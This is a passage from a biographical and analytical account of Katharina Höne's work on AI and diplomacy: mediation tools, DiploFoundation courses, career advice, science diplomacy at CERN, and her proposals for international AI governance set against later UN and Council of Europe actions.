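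Hirblinger's argument is a good correction to Höne, who ends her commentary by saying that mediation might get "a helping hand from AI". A mediator with 100,000 messages to read before a meeting can't turn down that help and has to rely on a summary whose contents were influenced by whoever designed the software. Höne did ask how the tools would affect mediation as a social and political process, but Hirblinger took the question much further.

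Some of Hirblinger's reasons for doubting that AI could work alone are now outdated. He wrote in 2021 that AI needed narrow, clearly defined tasks, but general-purpose models now handle open-ended ones. Dialogue Action mentions Habermas, a Google DeepMind system that has helped groups of people find common ground. Dialogue Action also raises the possibility that parties could send AI agents to negotiate and then approve the outcome themselves.

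The better argument for Höne's "never" is that the parties must consent to a mediator, and most would presumably still want a person. But two sides that distrusted every available human mediator might prefer a machine, especially one they had built together.

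## Teaching diplomats and positions on AI governance

Höne also taught the kind of officials who read her reports. According to ITIF, she developed two online courses early on at DiploFoundation, an eight-week course on negotiation skills and a ten-week course on education diplomacy made with the Center for Education Diplomacy.

Education diplomats use diplomatic skills to get very different groups to work together on education, according to Childhood Education International's *Education Diplomacy & Systems Leadership*. For example, someone who wants to open schools in a refugee camp may need a ministry, a UN agency and several donors to agree, but can't give orders to any of them.

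DiploFoundation still listed Negotiation Skills as a course in its *Annual Report 2020* (2021), but not among its certificate courses of 2023. Neither list includes education diplomacy, so that course had probably ended by 2020.

### The AI and science diplomacy courses

Höne's part in DiploFoundation's AI course is harder to establish. The course first ran in May 2019, about three months after the launch of her report on AI and diplomacy. Diplo's announcement, *New online course*, names no lecturers, and her biographies don't mention the course, though she was an obvious person to teach it. Diplo's *AI Technical Foundations, Policy Dimensions, and Governance Approaches online course* lists five people due to teach the February 2026 edition, including Marília Maciel and Lee Hibbard, her co-authors on the 2019 report. Höne had left Diplo by then and is not on the list.

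In November 2020 Höne and Kurbalija represented the Geneva Internet Platform, which DiploFoundation runs, at a conference on AI governance. That year the platform held three small sessions on AI for diplomats in Geneva. The diplomats used the Speech Generator to see how an AI system works internally and where a person still has to step in.

The science diplomacy course was also missing from the list in 2020 and present in 2023. Höne told CEBRI-Journal which of the course's topics had interested participants most, so she evidently knew it well, but she did not say that she had taught it.

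### How the online teaching works

DiploFoundation's online teaching relies on written text, initially because many students had slow internet connections. According to *e-Learning for small groups*, an early account in Digital Learning by one of the teachers, many early students lived in Africa, Asia or Oceania and had only a dial-up connection, sometimes in an internet café. Each lecture was a text of 3,000 to 4,000 words for the class to comment on, and the number and quality of a student's comments counted towards the final mark.

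This suits diplomats because many of them already know much about the subject. A consul who has handled an evacuation can correct the lecture in a comment that stays on the page for everyone else. The same teacher also saw a weakness, which is that colleagues from one organisation might hesitate to write what they really think, especially if their employer uses the course to decide promotions. A ministry that enrols a group of its own diplomats should probably worry about this.

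Small classes leave room for a lot of discussion. In 2020, 547 participants wrote 19,435 comments, about 35 each, and the moderators wrote another 9,560. Around nine in ten participants finish their courses, a very high rate for online learning, although many are supported by an employer or a scholarship. Finishing a course is also weak evidence that someone learned much from it.

Students also practise in simulations, such as mock negotiations. In a 2020 course on online meetings, participants took turns running the weekly Zoom session while staff caused technical and security problems without warning.

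In 2025 DiploFoundation began to cut its eight-week courses to four weeks because its students are busy, according to Diplo's *From classrooms to workflows*. The AI course, which one former student remembered as ten weeks long, now lasts six.

### Clients

Höne gave presentations, ran training or did research for seven public bodies, according to her biography in CEBRI-Journal. Four were the foreign ministries of Finland, Switzerland, South Africa and Namibia. The others were Switzerland's development agency, the African Union and the European External Action Service, which is the EU's diplomatic service.

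Finland commissioned research, but the biography leaves it mostly unclear which other kinds of work were for which clients. The African Union Commission hired DiploFoundation in 2019 for a project on digital policy, which led to an eight-week course for 22 people and a report on training in Africa. DiploFoundation does not name Höne in connection with either. It also ran three seminars for the European External Action Service in 2020, but those were about diplomatic protocol and a colleague taught them.

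### Advice to students

In the September 2023 interview, CEBRI-Journal asked Höne which skills would secure the best jobs in international relations. She was wary of the question. Advisers usually look at the skills employers want now and recommend a course in them. She said that none of the advice she heard when she started university 20 years earlier had lasted.

Her example was prompt writing, the skill of wording a request so that a chatbot gives a useful answer. Guides to it multiplied quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Höne thought students should experiment with prompts, but she doubted that this skill alone would secure a career. She was right, because newer models give good answers even to clumsy requests, and anyone can ask a chatbot to improve a prompt.

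She recommended "critical literacy" instead, meaning knowing enough about a technology to ask good questions about it. An official with this skill can ask who gains power from a new tool, whom it might harm and whether it would help with her own work. Critical literacy is close to the basic training for all staff that the 2019 report recommended to ministries. DiploFoundation's main AI course in 2025, the AI Apprenticeship, took a similar approach. Participants used AI tools on problems from their own jobs and also studied the ethics and rules.

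Höne also defended generalists. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin divided thinkers into hedgehogs, who pursue one big idea, and foxes, who have many interests and want to see how they fit together. She warned against taking the division too seriously, but told students who feel like foxes not to force themselves to become hedgehogs. She said that schools and institutions push people to specialise, and that the world needs "more visible foxes". More visible generalists may be good for the world, but her advice is of limited help to a student applying for a specialist job.

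### Boundary spanning and CERN

Höne's last piece of advice for generalists was to practise "boundary spanning", a term she took from science diplomacy that means connecting professions that would otherwise work apart. A boundary spanner might explain to a negotiator what a climate model can predict, and to the modellers what the negotiator needs to know and by when. She stressed that this work requires lasting networks and collaborations as well as passing on information. She thought it was central to solving some of the most important problems with AI.

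The idea continues an argument she made five years earlier with Kurbalija. In *Accelerating Basic Science in an Intergovernmental Framework*, Höne and Kurbalija (2018) studied CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, using existing research and expert interviews. A distinction between the "world of science" and the "world of diplomacy" recurred in both, and the paper ends with suggestions for training that brings the two worlds together.

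Höne and Kurbalija also argued that science diplomacy involves a tension between serving peace and serving national interests, so a country can join a laboratory both to work with former enemies and to benefit its own industry. They saw CERN's governance as a model because it gives scientists and diplomats fairly equal standing and protects scientific goals from narrow politics. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one representing its government and the other its scientific community. But particle physics has few immediate military or commercial uses, which probably makes it easier to protect than AI.

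*Building a Science Diplomacy Curriculum* (2020) reported that universities mostly taught science diplomacy through extracurricular courses and workshops, and that a structured foundational course was still lacking. Höne took part in a workshop on open science at a European science diplomacy event, and is listed as "Höhne" in the University of Giessen's *EuropeanScienceDiplomacy Programm*. Her present job includes training scientists and policymakers together.

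### Consensus and an international AI agency

CEBRI-Journal also asked whether states could agree on how to govern AI. Höne thought a global consensus on general principles was "very much possible", because Berridge had taught her that consensus requires only that nobody objects. She pointed to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, whose members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. She also expected the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then in preparation, to contain a global consensus on AI.

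The consensus rule also weakens agreements, because drafters have to take out whatever any one of almost 200 states cannot accept. Höne said this favours "the lowest common denominator". She called such an agreement only a starting point, though the best one available.

Höne worried that governments' approaches to AI were diverging. Countries had reacted very differently to ChatGPT, and groups of states were discussing AI among themselves, so she wanted a forum open to everyone. She also worried that countries with little capacity to develop or use AI would fall further behind, and she wanted international organisations to play a big part in preventing this.

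The UN secretary-general and others had suggested an international agency for AI. Höne asked how it would relate to bodies that already work on AI, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and whether it should cover AI in general or something narrower, such as peace and security. She argued that without binding international law an agency would be "toothless", and that the situation was too serious for another advisory body that issues recommendations. She favoured an agency that would act as the secretariat of a legally binding convention on AI, and thought it might also work on the digital divide.

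A convention binds only the states that join it, so willing governments could agree on strict rules without weakening them to win over the others. But the governments that stay out may be the ones with the most powerful AI. Höne had named the rivalry between the United States and China as a good example of how AI might change world politics, but she did not explain how to bring both countries into a convention.

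### What the UN did next

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, at the summit Höne had mentioned, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. DiploFoundation had trained diplomats in New York for the negotiations. Russia proposed a late amendment to the pact. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, then adopted the whole text without a vote. Höne was right that agreement was possible, but the consensus was rougher than the one she described, because a state objected and the majority set its objection aside.

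The compact is not legally binding. In it, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and each year summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

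States that accept a vague promise may still object when it becomes an institution. In this case, agreement broke down over who should sit on the panel. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

These decisions partly address Höne's questions. To limit overlap, the Assembly scheduled the dialogue's meetings alongside existing UN events. It restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes much of the peace and security work she had suggested as a possible focus. On the digital divide, the compact calls for ways to finance AI training and capacity in developing countries, but contributions would be voluntary.

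The UN has done much less on legal force than Höne wanted. She had said that another advisory body making recommendations would not be enough, and the panel's reports are not even supposed to prescribe policy.

The closest thing to her convention is a binding treaty on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside the UN with 46 member states, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Other countries can join, and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies. It also has no agency of the kind Höne proposed, only a regular conference of the states that join.

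### Catastrophic risk

Höne has written much more about the everyday use of AI than about whether it could cause a global catastrophe. The 2019 report on AI and diplomacy tried to avoid both hype and dystopia. In 2023 she sounded more worried, and told CEBRI-Journal that some applications could have "potentially devastating and far-reaching consequences". She used this to explain calls for an international agency. She did not name the applications, estimate how likely a disaster was or mention human extinction.

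The same year she took part in a consultation on AI governance held by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, as part of a group that the Future of Life Institute had brought together. The institute, a US non-profit, is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Joining its group does not show that Höne supported a pause or shared the institute's view of the risks. In the interview, the only lesson she drew from the experience was how difficult it is to reach consensus.

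Her general view of technology also leaves the question open. She compared AI to a hammer, which can build or destroy, but added that no technology is neutral because people make choices at every step of building and using it. She said they should take responsibility for those choices. This view applies well to a biased visa system or an autonomous weapon. Many people who fear extinction worry instead about an AI that pursues goals nobody chose for it, which she did not discuss.
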